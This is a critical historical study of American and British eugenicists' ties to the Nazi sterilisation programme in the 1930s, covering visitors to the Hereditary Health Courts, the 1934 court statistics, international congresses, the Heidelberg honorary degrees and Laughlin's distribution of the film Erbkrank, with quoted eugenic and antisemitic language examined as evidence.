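A German edition of the book appeared in 1930, three years before the law. When a representative of the American Committee on Maternal Health visited Germany in 1935, leaders of the sterilisation movement told her repeatedly that they had drafted the law only after careful study of California "as reported by Mr. Gosney and Dr. Popenoe". They said that a venture involving some one million people would have been impossible without experience from elsewhere. They had every reason to be gracious to an American guest, so the remark is good evidence of how they defended the law but weak evidence of how they drafted it.

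The Human Betterment Foundation supplied more material for that defence. In the second half of 1933 and early 1934, it mailed a pamphlet on California's experience to German racial hygienists and to the Nazi administrators who would enforce the law. The pamphlet presented sterilisation as protecting the patient, the family and society. It ended by arguing that a nation that asks its able citizens to risk their lives in war may ask a much smaller sacrifice of its "incapable" citizens in peacetime. Holmes had made the same argument in *Buck v. Bell*.

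Gosney added a covering letter to the copy he sent to an administrator of the Innere Mission, the German Protestant Church's welfare organisation. In it he said he was pleased that Germany's law had brought the number of "civilized people" living under such laws to more than 150 million. Popenoe opened his January 1934 survey with the same figure. Germany had about 65 million inhabitants, so it accounted for more than two-fifths of the total. This was a large gain for a foundation trying to persuade Americans that sterilisation was becoming normal, and the gain would have shrunk if the foundation had judged the German law unsound.

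Recipients of the pamphlet cited it, together with California's record, to justify the law. They included Hans Harmsen, who promoted eugenics for the Protestant Church, and Arthur Gütt and Herbert Linden, the two doctors in the Interior Ministry's health department. Linden also cited it in a speech to a government committee on population and race, where he argued that people opposed the German law because they expected Germany to enforce it with unprecedented thoroughness, not because of its contents. He was using American evidence about a much smaller programme to excuse that thoroughness, an issue Popenoe's caveat had left open.

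German material also reached America. In 1934 the California eugenics movement arranged to show an exhibition of the Nazi government's eugenics programme, with special attention to sterilisation, during the annual meeting of the American Public Health Association, and the public could see it at the Los Angeles County Museum. The newsletter of the American Eugenics Society's Southern California branch reported that viewers called it the finest thing of its kind ever produced, and urged members to tell their friends. In Virginia the same year Joseph DeJarnette, a leading campaigner for sterilisation, urged the state government to extend its law to more closely resemble the German one. American campaigners were now using the German law, which had itself been defended by citing American practice, to argue for more sterilisation at home.

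Der Erbarzt, a supplement to the German medical profession's main journal, then portrayed Popenoe as an internationally important eugenicist and said that the Human Betterment Foundation's journal had influence across the American continent. In 1936 German propagandists, worried about public acceptance of the law at home, publicised a survey by the foundation that had found that more than 90 per cent of Californians with some knowledge of sterilisation approved of it. A Nazi press service inferred that the more people knew, the more they would agree, and called for further public education. But the foundation existed to promote sterilisation, and much of what Californians knew about it may have come from the foundation's own literature.

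Robert Cook, another American eugenicist, had a similar, smaller exchange. In an article, he denied that Germany was using the law as a "racial purifier" and asked for an "objective view" of it. Heinrich Schade, a committed supporter of Nazi race policy at a Frankfurt institute, reviewed the article and called it "very objective and accurate".

The practical evidence that sterilisation worked came largely from California, where it was collected by an organisation that campaigned for sterilisation. The Germans cited that evidence as foreign experience, and Popenoe cited the Germans' expertise as a reason to trust their law. A German reader in the mid-1930s could easily have believed that experts in the two countries had reached the same conclusion separately. Their work was only partly independent, in that Rüdin and his colleagues had their own research on the families of psychiatric patients.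 Neither side had tested the diagnoses that both programmes relied on.

Charles Goethe, a banker and a trustee of the foundation, travelled to Germany on business every year and studied its eugenic measures there. After one visit he wrote to Gosney that Gosney's work had powerfully shaped the opinions of the intellectuals behind Hitler's programme. "You have really jolted into action a great government of 60,000,000 people," he wrote, and he wanted Gosney to carry the thought for the rest of his life. Historians often quote the letter as proof of American influence. It may well exaggerate, because Goethe was repeating what his hosts had told him to a friend who would enjoy hearing it. But it shows how the foundation's leaders could come to regard the German law as their own achievement, which made it very hard for them to criticise it.

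After 1945, according to Mehler, Popenoe and Osborn formed the editorial committee of Eugenical News, so Popenoe was in a position to correct the record. In June 1946 the journal published its only article on the fate of German eugenics, which described the field as a casualty of the war and gave news of German scientists whom American readers knew, among them Otmar von Verschuer. Verschuer's former student Josef Mengele had sent him the organs and skeletons of people murdered at Auschwitz. Mehler writes that no American eugenics journal ever looked into this.

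## Visitors to the sterilisation courts

Paul Popenoe judged the German courts from journals he read in California, but other foreigners went to Germany to see how the law worked. William W. Peter, secretary of the American Public Health Association, travelled there for six months in 1933 and 1934. Marie Kopp, an American researcher, spent six months there in 1935. Lothrop Stoddard, an author known for warning that other races threatened white supremacy, went in the first winter of the war. All three reported that officials ran the programme fairly. Eliot Slater, a British psychiatrist who had done research in Munich, gave a much more mixed account in *German Eugenics in Practice* (1936), in the British journal Eugenics Review.

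### How foreigners got in

According to Kuhl, Nazi race and health administrators introduced visiting American eugenicists to senior politicians and scientists, and arranged for them to visit research institutes, public health departments and Hereditary Health Courts. German racial hygienists had instructions to treat foreign guests with special courtesy. Court hearings were closed to the public, so foreigners who were admitted could watch proceedings that most Germans could not.

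The officials had little to hide about the courts' formal procedure, and a visitor checking for safeguards would have found them. But Ley (2024) points out in *Eugenic compulsory sterilization in Sachsenhausen concentration camp* that the rules also made the courts put the supposed interests of the "people's community" before those of the person in front of them, which was much harder to notice on a tour.

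| | Who paid | How access came about | What the visitor saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter, 1933–34 | Karl Schurz Foundation | Officials in charge of the new health and race measures received him | Most regions of Germany, and training conferences for doctors |
| Kopp, 1935 | Oberlander Fellowship | Scientists at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes helped her get permission | Hospitals, public agencies, court judges and many case histories |
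| Stoddard, 1939–40 | Travelled for the North American Newspaper Alliance | Racial hygienists and Nazi leaders recommended him | Four cases at an appeal court in Berlin |
| Slater, mid-1930s | His article names no funder | He was doing his own research in Munich | Clinics, research institutes, medical reports and published appeal cases |

The people Peter and Kopp chose to meet may explain their conclusions better than payment does. Kuhl mentions no German government money for either of them. In his account, the three Americans met officials, doctors, judges and scientists, but none of them interviewed a person who had been sterilised.

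A visit could also lead a guest to help the hosts. Marion Norton, a sterilisation campaigner from New Jersey, visited in 1938. Falk Ruttke, one of the law's official commentators, asked her to write English captions for a German sterilisation film. She gladly did so, bought a copy for her own organisation, and later published a pamphlet summarising the law for Americans.

### Peter's two articles

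Peter went too early to learn much about the courts. They opened in January 1934, and his article in the American Journal of Public Health came out within about three months. He could study mostly preparations, including the conferences that trained German doctors to carry out the law. He nevertheless assured American public health doctors that the Hereditary Health Courts and the higher courts would guarantee that the law was applied correctly. He thought the government was acting in a "legally and scientifically fair way".

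Much of Peter's case for the law was economic. Germany had lost its colonies, owed large debts and had to support the unemployed and the old. He concluded that the country needed to sterilise most of its 700,000 disabled people, whom he called "social irresponsibles" and "a great deal of waste". He wrote that the programme was "a logical thing" to anyone who lived in Germany for some time.

The courts had to decide whether a particular person had a hereditary disease. Germany's poverty, which he could have learned about in six months there, had no bearing on that question. The economic argument is also hard to reconcile with his faith in a fair trial. If the country needed to sterilise a majority of disabled people, a court that often refused would have been an obstacle.

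Peter wrote very differently for Neues Volk, a popular magazine published by the Nazi Party's Racial Political Office. In Kuhl's summary, Peter described a dream in which a few strong people carried crippled, blind and deaf people on their backs. A strong blond man told him that he had carried his burden since his youth, without knowing why, and would carry it until he died. The old man on his back had ten children. Peter then noticed a group with much lighter loads and hardly any disabled babies. One of them explained that since 1934 they had stopped the "misfortunate" from reproducing, with doctors and lawyers deciding each case. Peter ended by saying that an overtaxed world was waiting hopefully for the result of Germany's "great enterprise".

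American doctors had read an argument about safeguards that somebody could in principle have checked. Peter gave German readers a fable in which the law had already succeeded, though he was writing in the year it took effect. Even the law's admirers expected success to take much longer, and Popenoe had praised Hitler for thinking in terms of 600 years. Slater reported in *German Eugenics in Practice* that German critics of the law were citing calculations by the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and others showing that sterilisation removes rare recessive genes extremely slowly.

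Readers of Neues Volk might themselves face a Hereditary Health Court, or have a relative who did. In Kuhl's summary, Peter did not tell them how to appeal. An author can reasonably write differently for doctors and the general public, but the magazine article shows that Peter was campaigning for the law in the same year that he vouched for its fairness. Few of the doctors who read him in America would have known about his campaigning.

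### Kopp's case histories

Kopp had far better material. She had visited Germany in 1932, before Hitler took power, which gave her a basis for comparison. In 1935 she could interview court judges, hospital heads, surgeons, psychiatrists and social workers, and visit any public agency connected with her study. She also had experience with large sets of records, having published a book in 1934 on ten thousand case histories from the Birth Control Clinical Research Bureau (Hansen and King, 2013, *Sterilization and Murder in Nazi Germany*).

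She told American eugenicists that German officials took "all possible safeguards" against miscarriages of justice. She was convinced that "the law is administered in entire fairness", without discrimination by class, race, creed or politics. She said she could speak with confidence because she had examined "case histories in large number" and knew the courts' proceedings. *Nazi and American Eugenicists (1937)*, in German History in Documents and Images, reprints the statement from Kuhl, who found it in a history written by Norton, a fellow campaigner.

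Kopp could have learned from the case histories only what the doctors and judges involved in the cases had written in the applications, medical opinions and judgments. If a doctor had mistaken some other illness for hereditary epilepsy, the file would have described a patient with hereditary epilepsy.

Slater came across such a mistake. A doctor's daughter began to have brief absences at puberty, which developed over the years into major epileptic fits. Her father learned that someone would have to report her for sterilisation, and he took her from doctor to doctor to prove that the fits had an outside cause. A well-known neurosurgeon found a large cyst in her brain and removed it, and the fits stopped. Slater wrote that nobody could publish cases like this, because they might bring the law into disrepute if they were at all frequent. Most patients did not have a father with medical training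 and contacts, and if she had not had one, her papers could easily have looked sound to Kopp.

Kopp might have caught some errors by asking a psychiatrist from outside Germany to re-examine a sample of the patients. She could also have counted how often the courts refused to order sterilisation, and compared those cases with the ones they approved. Kuhl reports no such count, and "in large number" could mean that she read fifty files or five thousand.

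She argued that the law rested on thirty years of research led by Ernst Rüdin at the Kaiser Wilhelm institute for psychiatry in Munich. Scientists at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes had helped her get permission for her study, and they were unlikely to direct her towards evidence that the research was wrong.

Kopp's claim about race was also very narrow. She praised the sterilisation law as part of a wider eugenics programme, but she could say that discrimination played no part only by leaving out the rest of that programme. In September 1935, the year of her visit, Germany banned marriages between Jews and people "with German blood", in the wording that The Ecclesiastical Review printed for American Catholics the following July, though the sterilisation law itself still did not mention race. Couples also had to prove "Aryan" descent to get the government marriage loans she described, which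 were worth up to $480, with a quarter cancelled for each baby.

### Kopp's figure for deaths

According to Kuhl, Kopp also found it remarkable that only 0.4 per cent of the women died from the operation, which he gives as "a total of 4,500 women". The two figures cannot both be right for the same group. At that rate, 4,500 deaths would mean that surgeons had operated on more than 1.1 million women, nearly three times the usual estimate for both sexes over the whole Nazi period.

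The explanation is probably in Kuhl's footnote. He cites a talk that Kopp gave in 1937 and her 1936 article in the American Sociological Review, and then adds the historian Gisela Bock's finding that women made up 90 per cent of the 5,000 people who died. Ninety per cent of 5,000 is 4,500. The total therefore almost certainly comes from Bock's estimate for the whole period and not from Kopp. (Rohloff reads Bock as giving an even higher number, 5,000 to 6,000 women.)

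The 0.4 per cent rate does look like Kopp's own. It is close to the 0.45 per cent in the official German statistics published in 1936, so she may well have got it from German officials or doctors. If it was correct, about 110 of the 27,958 women whom the courts ordered sterilised in 1934 would have died. Kopp called the rate low and attributed it to the women's good general health, but one death in 250 is a lot for an operation that healthy women did not need and most had not asked for.

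### Stoddard at the appeal court

Stoddard got closer to a court at work than Peter had. He was in Germany as a newspaper correspondent, but Time remarked that his racial theories made him "persona grata to Nazis". He interviewed Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and met Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and Hitler. William Shirer, an American reporter who had been there since 1934, complained that the propaganda ministry favoured Stoddard because Nazi school textbooks featured his writings.

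With recommendations from German racial hygienists and his contacts in the party and the state, Stoddard sat in on a session of the higher court in Charlottenburg, Berlin. Kuhl lists the four cases Stoddard reported. Stoddard described the first person as an "apelike" man with a history of homosexuality, a Jewish wife and three "ne'er-do-well children". None of these was a ground for sterilisation under the law. The second was "an obvious manic-depressive", in Kuhl's summary, and Stoddard had no doubt that the court should order sterilisation. The other two were a deaf-mute girl of eighteen with several "unfortunate" hereditary factors in her family, and a girl of seventeen with a mental disability who worked as a helper in a cheap restaurant.

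He left convinced that the court followed the law strictly and that its judgments were "almost too conservative". But he had no way to test a diagnosis, and he seems to have relied heavily on how people looked. Four cases were also far too few to show how a national system worked, and an appeal court was particularly unrepresentative because most people whom the lower courts ordered sterilised never reached one.

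In his 1940 book, *Into the Darkness*, Stoddard called the programme "scientific and truly humanitarian". He also wrote that the "physical elimination" of Jews from the Third Reich would soon settle the "Jews problem". Time's reviewer found the book's picture of the Nazi state more vivid because Stoddard "was impressed". A sympathetic witness can be useful, since he may report things that a critic would never have been allowed to see, but that does not make Stoddard's verdict on the courts more reliable. During his stay, asylums were already filling in the forms that medical assessors used to choose which patients would be killed.

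Other Berlin cases show how little a guest at a hearing could learn about what happened outside the courtroom. Between late 1937 and mid-1942, SS doctors at Sachsenhausen, a concentration camp near the city, applied to the Berlin Hereditary Health Court for the sterilisation of more than 100 prisoners. Ley found that until March 1939 the camp ignored every order to bring a prisoner to court. Sometimes the judges insisted on hearing the prisoner. In August 1938 they went to the camp to hear Otto B., whom the camp doctor had reported as schizophrenic, and rejected the application. In other cases they decided from the files because they thought the facts were clear.

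In March 1938 the court ordered the sterilisation of Johannes W., a 55-year-old prisoner, in his absence. He appealed, and the appeal court heard him in person and overturned the order on 6 October. The ruling reached the camp on 15 October, but the SS did not give it to him. Five days later they took him to hospital, where a surgeon sterilised him. The Reich Justice Ministry later complained to Himmler's staff about the illegal operation.

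Ley describes the members of these courts as devoted supporters of the regime and its eugenic aims, yet they sometimes took procedure seriously. Stoddard may therefore have accurately described what he saw in the courtroom, but he could not have learned there whether a person who won an appeal would be safe.

### The figures for 1934

Visitors could have checked the courts' published statistics without help from their hosts. The official journal Deutsche Justiz published the figures for 1934 on 24 May 1935, and by July the Eugenics Review had reported the total of some 56,000 sterilisations to its British readers. The figures came too late for Peter, but Kopp published her findings in 1936 and 1937, and Stoddard had more than four years to look them up.

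Before May 1935, outsiders could only guess at the scale of the sterilisations. In February of that year, *Sterilisation* (1935), a short report in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, put the number of orders for 1934 at up to 200,000. Time, apparently covering the same German court ruling on foreigners, called the number of people sterilised a "State secret" and added up partial figures to get a total well over 2,500.

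The Ecclesiastical Review reprinted official figures showing an approval rate of about 94 per cent, based only on the 56,244 sterilisation orders and 3,692 refusals. The courts disposed of roughly 4,500 more cases in other ways, so orders made up 87 per cent of all the cases they dealt with.

People appealed against 8,219 of the orders, or 14.6 per cent. By the end of the year the higher courts had dealt with 5,245 appeals, granting 377 and refusing 4,559, so about 7 per cent succeeded. These totals correct the lower counts given earlier. Based on the average success rates in each court, someone who fought a case through both had about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding sterilisation.

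Some cases were filtered out before they reached a judge, so these rates do not prove that the courts were unfair. According to the University of Oregon summary, only two-thirds of the 388,400 reports in 1934 and 1935 led to court proceedings.

But the filter was poor. According to *Sterilisation on eugenic grounds in the Opole region of Silesia, 1934–1944*, a doctor's application needed only one doctor's signature, whatever that doctor's speciality. The German author Bostroem, whose paper Slater discusses in *Appeals Against Sterilization*, complained that doctors were reporting 60-year-old alcoholics and 10-year-old children. Bostroem also warned against bringing cases that were found to be unwarranted only after months of expensive proceedings. Given such haphazard reporting, an approval rate of 94 per cent should have worried a visitor.

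The low success rate of appeals is also hard to interpret. The higher court had the same mix of a judge and doctors as the lower one and applied the same law. It could correct a misreading of the rules, but was much less likely to correct a belief about heredity that both courts shared. People did not necessarily accept the roughly 85 per cent of orders that went unchallenged. Slater wrote that patients seldom protested because "they know that if they did it would have no effect."

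He also found that appeal rates varied widely around the national average, from 1 per cent of orders in some areas to as many as two-thirds in others. In Bavaria, the authorities seized and destroyed pamphlets, found among Catholics, that advised every patient to appeal. Differences in patients' illnesses could hardly explain such wide variation in appeal rates. Whether people appealed probably depended a great deal on who advised them and how much they feared the authorities.

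Kopp could have seen from the courts' approval rate that the safeguards she praised rarely changed the outcome, and that would have given her a reason to ask why. The rate could not have shown whether the diagnoses were right, whether the conditions were hereditary or whether a state should operate on people by force.

### Why Slater reported more

Slater calculated from the published figures that 56,000 operations a year would sterilise about two in every thousand people of fertile age. If that rate continued, the average person would have about a 4 per cent chance of being sterilised in their lifetime. He warned that the first year might not be typical, but his calculation gave readers a sense of scale that Kopp's talk of safeguards did not.

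He had other advantages. He was in Munich to study the relatives of people with manic-depressive illness, probably at Rüdin's institute, and the law affected his own work. In the article's section *Sterilization and Research*, he says most relatives were remarkably willing to help, but quite a number needed persistent reassurance that nobody would use their information in a way they would not like. He could not know why others never replied.

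German colleagues also told Slater things an official guide would probably have kept quiet. Workers at one institute said they would not report people who took part in pure research, but considered themselves obliged to report any participant who received treatment, even the continuation of a diabetic diet. Nearly all the participants were volunteers, whom nurses and social workers had persuaded to come. Slater was left with "a very disagreeable impression".

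He noted what doctors gained or lost by reporting patients. In towns with several doctors, the one who reported least could attract patients from the others, so most reported only when they had to. In Baden, doctors seemed to think that more reports would please their superiors, and they needed a circular telling them to report only people who could have children. Senior assistants at psychiatric clinics added to their small salaries with fees for reports on patients. The psychiatrist Kleist did not classify certain psychoses as schizophrenia, though most other clinicians would have, so his clinic did not report them.

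Slater's account of feeblemindedness is hard to reconcile with Kopp's claim that class did not matter. The official test included questions about who Bismarck was and why people built taller houses in towns than in the country. But German doctors looked mainly for a persistent failure to hold down any position in life, and if the person also had a poor school record, they might diagnose feeblemindedness almost regardless of the answers. In towns they found many candidates by accident, when people went to hospital with appendicitis or asked a charity or public assistance office for help. Poor people were therefore more likely to come to official attention, and their poverty could then count as evidence against them.

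The nine appeal cases in *Appeals Against Sterilization* show how inconsistent the rulings could be. One court spared three "imbecile" males aged 14, 15 and 19 because they could do useful farm work. Another upheld an order against a violent repeat offender who had no proven mental defect, because it held that his behaviour justified assuming one. Slater also knew of a Frankfurt musician with manic-depressive illness who won his appeal because of his unusual talent. He knew of an officer in the SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force, whom hospital authorities had saved from sterilisation after a slight attack of schizophrenia.

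Slater saw these problems even though he did not oppose eugenics. He complained that the ruling on the three farm workers encouraged them "to propagate their kind". He thought the law might become more just if it also covered the healthy identical twin of a person already facing sterilisation. He was impressed by some of the medical work. After reading a long report that attributed a patient's mental deficiency to syphilis rather than heredity, he wrote that any reputable clinic would give a patient "full and unbiased consideration".

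His training helped, because he could disagree with a diagnosis. A court had found a 25-year-old woman feebleminded, partly because her father was a "psychopath" and her mother had spent ten years in an asylum. Slater noticed that she had done normally at school and had apparently deteriorated later, and he suspected schizophrenia. (He added that this would also have justified sterilising her.)

But his most useful method was to compare one court with another and one district with the next, which required neither medical training nor private informants. He took the nine appeal cases from Bostroem's paper. Peter and Kopp mostly described the safeguards, although Kopp was better placed than he was to make these comparisons, because she had conducted interviews and had access to case histories from several parts of Germany.

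Slater's report has serious weaknesses of its own. He often relied on unnamed informants, and his article quotes no one who had been sterilised. He wrote that the authorities had not yet needed to use direct force, which is hard to reconcile with Bock's account of surgeons operating on people who resisted. He seems to have accepted what German doctors told him about this, although "a well-informed source" had also told him that there was much resentment throughout the country.

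## Congresses, honorary degrees and the regime's use of foreign approval

Individual visitors such as Peter and Kopp gave the German government favourable reports, but a single vote at an international meeting could give it the approval of a whole profession. Officials therefore worked hard to fill such meetings with Germans and publicise the results. They also courted individual Americans with honorary degrees and supplied a propaganda film that Harry Laughlin promoted to American schools.

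### A resolution that never mentioned Germany

The International Federation of Eugenic Organizations, which linked the national eugenics societies, met in Zurich in the summer of 1934. Its delegates unanimously passed a resolution and sent it to the prime ministers of the major Western powers. They declared, in the text Kuhl quotes, that eugenic research and practice were of "the highest and most urgent importance" to all civilised countries. They recommended that governments adopt eugenic principles "with suitable regional modifications".

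The resolution did not refer to Germany, and a delegate who wanted only voluntary sterilisation could have voted for it in good conscience. Heinz Kürten, who led a committee to drive Jewish doctors out of their posts, nevertheless said the conference had shown the world's eugenicists how important Germany's measures were. In March 1935 Walter Gross, head of the Nazi Party's Racial Political Office, told foreign diplomats and journalists that the resolution was central to any assessment of German race policy.

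The setting made this interpretation easier. Ernst Rüdin led the conference, and the Germans were the largest delegation. Falk Ruttke, Rüdin's co-author on the official commentary on the sterilisation law, gave the talk that attracted the most interest. He presented the law as part of a larger programme that included new farms for families of "good stock".

Gross later said that German and foreign scientists had argued at length in Zurich about whether the Nazis would sterilise only the hereditarily "ill" or would also use the law to get rid of politicians from the Weimar Republic. If his account is accurate, the delegates were worried about the same kind of misuse as Eugenical News had been.

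The German Interior Ministry told the Propaganda Ministry that it wanted a "quantitatively and qualitatively excellent representation" of German scholars at the federation's meetings, and three more German institutes joined the federation in 1935 and 1936. At the next conference, in the Dutch town of Scheveningen in 1936, 15 of the 36 delegates in Kuhl's list came from Germany, compared with three each from the United States and England. Ruttke handed out the law and its amendments in four foreign languages, and one Dutch geneticist objected to compulsory sterilisation.

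The Völkischer Beobachter reported that leading racial hygienists of nearly all civilised nations had "accepted the correctness of the measures implemented in Germany". More than two-fifths of the delegates were German, and some had helped to write or administer the law, but a German reader would have imagined a panel of foreigners.

### Clarence Campbell in Berlin

A union of population scientists had begun planning its 1935 congress in 1931, before Hitler took power. Its leaders kept Berlin as the site although they recognised that the Nazi government would use the event for its own purposes. Raymond Pearl, the union's American president, feared that population science would become politicised. He still accepted a vice-presidency of the congress as "a great honor", but was then unable to attend.

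Truman State University's archive record *International Congress for Population Study* (1935) dates the meeting to 26 August–1 September. Germans gave 59 of the 126 papers. Eugen Fischer, who co-wrote the textbook Hitler was said to have read in prison, presided. Laughlin was a vice-president but stayed in America, and sent a paper on sterilisation and an exhibit of twelve charts and publications.

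The senior American present was Clarence Campbell, a New York doctor and president of the Eugenics Research Association. According to Time's *GERMANY*, he had given up a fashionable practice to devote himself to eugenics. Campbell told the congress that Hitler, guided by the nation's anthropologists and "social philosophers", had built a racial policy that "promises to be epochal in racial history". He said other nations would have to follow the German pattern or fall behind. At the closing banquet he proposed a toast "to that great leader, Adolf Hitler".

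Leon Whitney and the Eugenical News reviewer had defended the sterilisation law by insisting that it had nothing to do with Jews. Campbell did not use this defence. Time quotes him as saying that the difference between Jew and "Aryan" was "as unsurmountable as that between black and white". Arthur Gütt, whose department ran the sterilisation programme, told the same congress that coming marriage rules would treat a union between an "Aryan" and a "non-Aryan" like one between people with hereditary illnesses. Those who heard these speeches had little excuse for thinking that German officials kept eugenics and antisemitism separate.

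The German press quoted Campbell "by the yard", as Time put it, while delegates who disagreed with Nazi eugenics mostly kept quiet. The New York Times reported on the congress on its third day, in *Population Parley Hears Nazi Praise* (1935). Campbell repeated his praise the following spring in *The German Racial Policy* (Campbell, 1936), published in Eugenical News. He complained that "anti-Nazi propaganda" had obscured the policy's importance and wrote that "no earnest eugenicist can fail to give approbation" to it. He said the policy came from the considered conclusions of Germany's anthropologists, biologists and sociologists, and he was impressed that officials had already recorded more than 600,000 family pedigrees.

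Der Erbarzt, the medical supplement that had praised Popenoe, then printed a German translation of Campbell's article. Der Angriff, a popular Nazi newspaper, quoted the article as the view of a well-known scientist in an internationally accepted journal. But the journal was the official organ of the Eugenics Research Association, and Campbell was the association's honorary president by then. Publication there did not show that anyone without a stake in eugenics had checked his claims.

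Another German newspaper reported a speech in Toronto in which Campbell called for the sterilisation of 10 per cent of the population. Its headline said that American researchers, not just Campbell, were demanding the sterilisation law for the whole world. Kuhl found that the Nazi press quoted Campbell more often than any other foreign scientist. But Campbell was unusually enthusiastic, even for an American eugenicist, so the number of quotations is better evidence of what editors were looking for than of what foreign scientists thought.

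### Honorary degrees from Heidelberg

In 1936 the Propaganda Ministry planned to use the Berlin Olympics and the 550th anniversary of the University of Heidelberg to advertise Nazi achievements abroad. Representatives of 31 nations came to Heidelberg, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's online page *Letter from James Conant to Charles Singer*.

Some institutions sent a delegate despite having little enthusiasm for the hosts, and the organisers could still count them among their guests. University of Michigan's *In the Face of Fascists* recounts that the president of Yale sent a delegate even though he had called German universities the "passive tools of a sinister dictatorship". Columbia's president called his acceptance "a matter of administrative routine".

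Heidelberg gave honorary degrees to Laughlin and to Foster Kennedy, an American psychiatrist who advocated killing mentally disabled people. Three years later Kennedy resigned from the Euthanasia Society of the United States because it supported only voluntary euthanasia, for people who had once been well. He wanted the law to allow the killing of "creatures born defective" if a medical board thought their future hopeless.

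The university honoured Laughlin for his "services on behalf of racial hygiene" (University of Virginia, *Eugenics Exhibit 4.6*). His diploma called him a "farseeing representative of racial policy in America". Carl Schneider, the dean of medicine, who later served as a scientific adviser to the killing programme, had offered him the degree. Laughlin accepted with "deep gratitude". He wrote that he valued the honour doubly because Germany had nurtured the "human seed-stock" that later founded his own country (Laughlin, 1936, *H. Laughlin letter to C. Schneider acknowledging honorary degree*).

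Laughlin did not go to Heidelberg. The ceremony was about six weeks after the offer, and he told Schneider that this was too soon to arrange leave from work. Kuhl suspects he also feared the publicity. American newspapers were attacking the jubilee, and the Carnegie Institution, which paid for his Eugenics Record Office, was becoming more critical of the office's work. He collected the diploma from the German consulate in New York that December.

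Laughlin had thought well of German eugenics for years, so the degree cannot have caused his good opinion, but it did give him a reason to keep it. He wrote to Schneider that he regarded the award as evidence of "a common understanding of German and American scientists" about eugenics, treating an honour for one man as a sign of agreement between two scientific communities. Propagandists were treating Campbell's speeches the same way.

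German institutions and Hitler himself had complimented American eugenicists before. In 1934 the University of Frankfurt offered an honorary doctorate to Henry Fairfield Osborn, the palaeontologist who had led the American Museum of Natural History for 25 years, and he travelled to Germany to accept it. Whitney recalled in an unpublished autobiography that one of Hitler's staff had requested a copy of Whitney's book on sterilisation, and that Hitler had sent a letter of thanks. When Whitney showed the letter to Madison Grant, who wrote *The Passing of the Great Race*, Grant smiled and showed him one of his own, in which Hitler called Grant's book "his Bible". The story depends on Whitney's memory, but it shows how much such attention meant to him.

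### Laughlin distributes a Nazi film

In 1936 Laughlin bought an English version of *Erbkrank* ("Hereditarily Ill"), a propaganda film. Gross's Racial Political Office had made it in the style of a silent film, with captions, to persuade Germans to support sterilisation. The film showed disabled patients in a fine modern asylum and contrasted them with healthy children in city slums. One caption gave the cost of keeping four "feebleminded" siblings in institutions as 153,000 marks. Another described many "idiots" as lower than animals.

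Laughlin wrote in Eugenical News that the film contained "no racial propaganda of any sort". He said its purpose was to teach people about the soundness of family stock "regardless of race". According to Kuhl, the film promoted the idea that Jews were especially prone to mental disability and moral deviance. Laughlin had seen it, so he was either misleading his readers or did not consider such a claim about Jews propaganda. The second is quite possible, since his own statements about Jews drew public criticism. Either way, readers who relied on his description would have been wrong about the point that most worried the law's critics.

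After a showing of the film at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, Laughlin prepared a slightly altered version called *Eugenics in Germany*. His assistant, Alice Hellmer, told the SS Office for Race and Settlement about the plan. The millionaire Wickliffe Draper and his Pioneer Fund paid for distribution, and the Eugenics Record Office advertised the film to biology teachers in 3,000 high schools.

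The film played 28 times between March 1937 and December 1938. Even if every showing was at a different school, it reached fewer than one in a hundred of the schools on the mailing list. The Nazi press still reported a success. One newspaper said the film had made an "exceptionally strong impression" on American eugenicists, which may well have been true, though they needed the least persuading of any Americans.

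### Why officials wanted foreign voices

The regime used foreign approval to influence both Germans and people in other countries. Nazi officials expected favourable statements from well-known foreigners to convince the German public that scientists abroad supported the race policies and considered them sound. People in other countries often dismissed German scientists as puppets of the regime, so an American with no obvious reason to please Hitler was more believable. Gross said that the word of foreign scientists could balance "the opinion of a hundred chatterers".

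Officials adapted their claims of foreign support to the audience. During the Olympics, the Racial Political Office told foreign guests that German policy rested on the "internationally accepted" science of racial hygiene, and pointed to eugenic measures in the United States and Scandinavia. A few weeks later, Gerhard Wagner, the head of the Nazi doctors' organisation, spoke to party members at the Nuremberg rally. In *Race and Population Policy* (Wagner, 1936), he mentioned decisions by foreign and international scientific societies that agreed with Germany's measures, and he said that scholarly critics were becoming fewer even abroad.

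In the same speech Wagner told those critics that Nazi thinking about heredity ultimately came from "our National Socialist convictions", and that Hitler "alone" had put it at the centre of the state. The regime welcomed foreign agreement, but on this account scientific disagreement could not have changed its policy. Experts have very little influence over a government that will publicise their approval but ignore their objections.

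Propagandists also explained unfavourable opinion in the United States by claiming that "reasonable" scientists understood German policy, while a supposedly Jewish-controlled press misled the public. This antisemitic theory let them treat praise as scientific judgement and dismiss criticism as a plot. American eugenicists often shared the theory, as Campbell's complaint about "anti-Nazi propaganda" suggests.

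### How Eugen Fischer kept his post

A scientist's foreign reputation could also protect him in Germany. In 1933 Nazi officials and rival race researchers attacked Fischer, who directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology in Berlin. They disliked his past cooperation with Catholic and Social Democratic eugenicists. He had also said in a public lecture that February that the results of marriages between Jews and other Germans were very hard to judge, which was not the party's position.

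Fischer answered with a written declaration of loyalty, which Kuhl quotes. He said he had done everything in his power to serve heredity, racial hygiene and population policy, which he called the most important part of Nazi ideology. He reminded the government that people in all foreign countries followed what he said about race. He wrote, "I know what would be thought" if the authorities stopped him from speaking in public.

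The Interior Ministry accepted the argument. It told Richard Walther Darré, the agriculture minister and Fischer's main opponent, that it still had reservations about Fischer but needed to keep him. A break with him would suggest to people in Germany and abroad that he objected to the race policy and that the policy contradicted science.

Fischer had to make concessions in return for this protection. He parted with Hermann Muckermann, the Catholic head of his eugenics department, lost the presidency of the German Society for Racial Hygiene to Rüdin, and became more careful in public. By the summer of 1935 he was presiding over the Berlin congress, where he singled out Campbell's "excellent remarks" in his closing speech.

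Foreign delegates could easily have taken Fischer's presence as an eminent scientist's freely given endorsement. Pearl honoured him as distinguished and broad-minded. Kuhl writes that American eugenicists thought the close ties between German scientists and the government were a guarantee against abuse, and that outsiders often failed to see the power struggles behind the apparent agreement. Fischer's continued presence was partly why foreigners trusted the policy, and their trust in him was part of the reason he kept his position.

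### Did opinion change?

In 1939 Gross described the growing acceptance of German race policy abroad as one of the regime's greatest achievements of the previous six years, comparable to its political, military and economic successes, but he was assessing his own department's work. Most of the other claims of success also come from propagandists. A representative of his office in Baden told an internal meeting in December 1934 that the counter-propaganda had begun to work "only after one year". That remark is slightly better evidence because it was not meant for publication, but he too was reporting on his own organisation.

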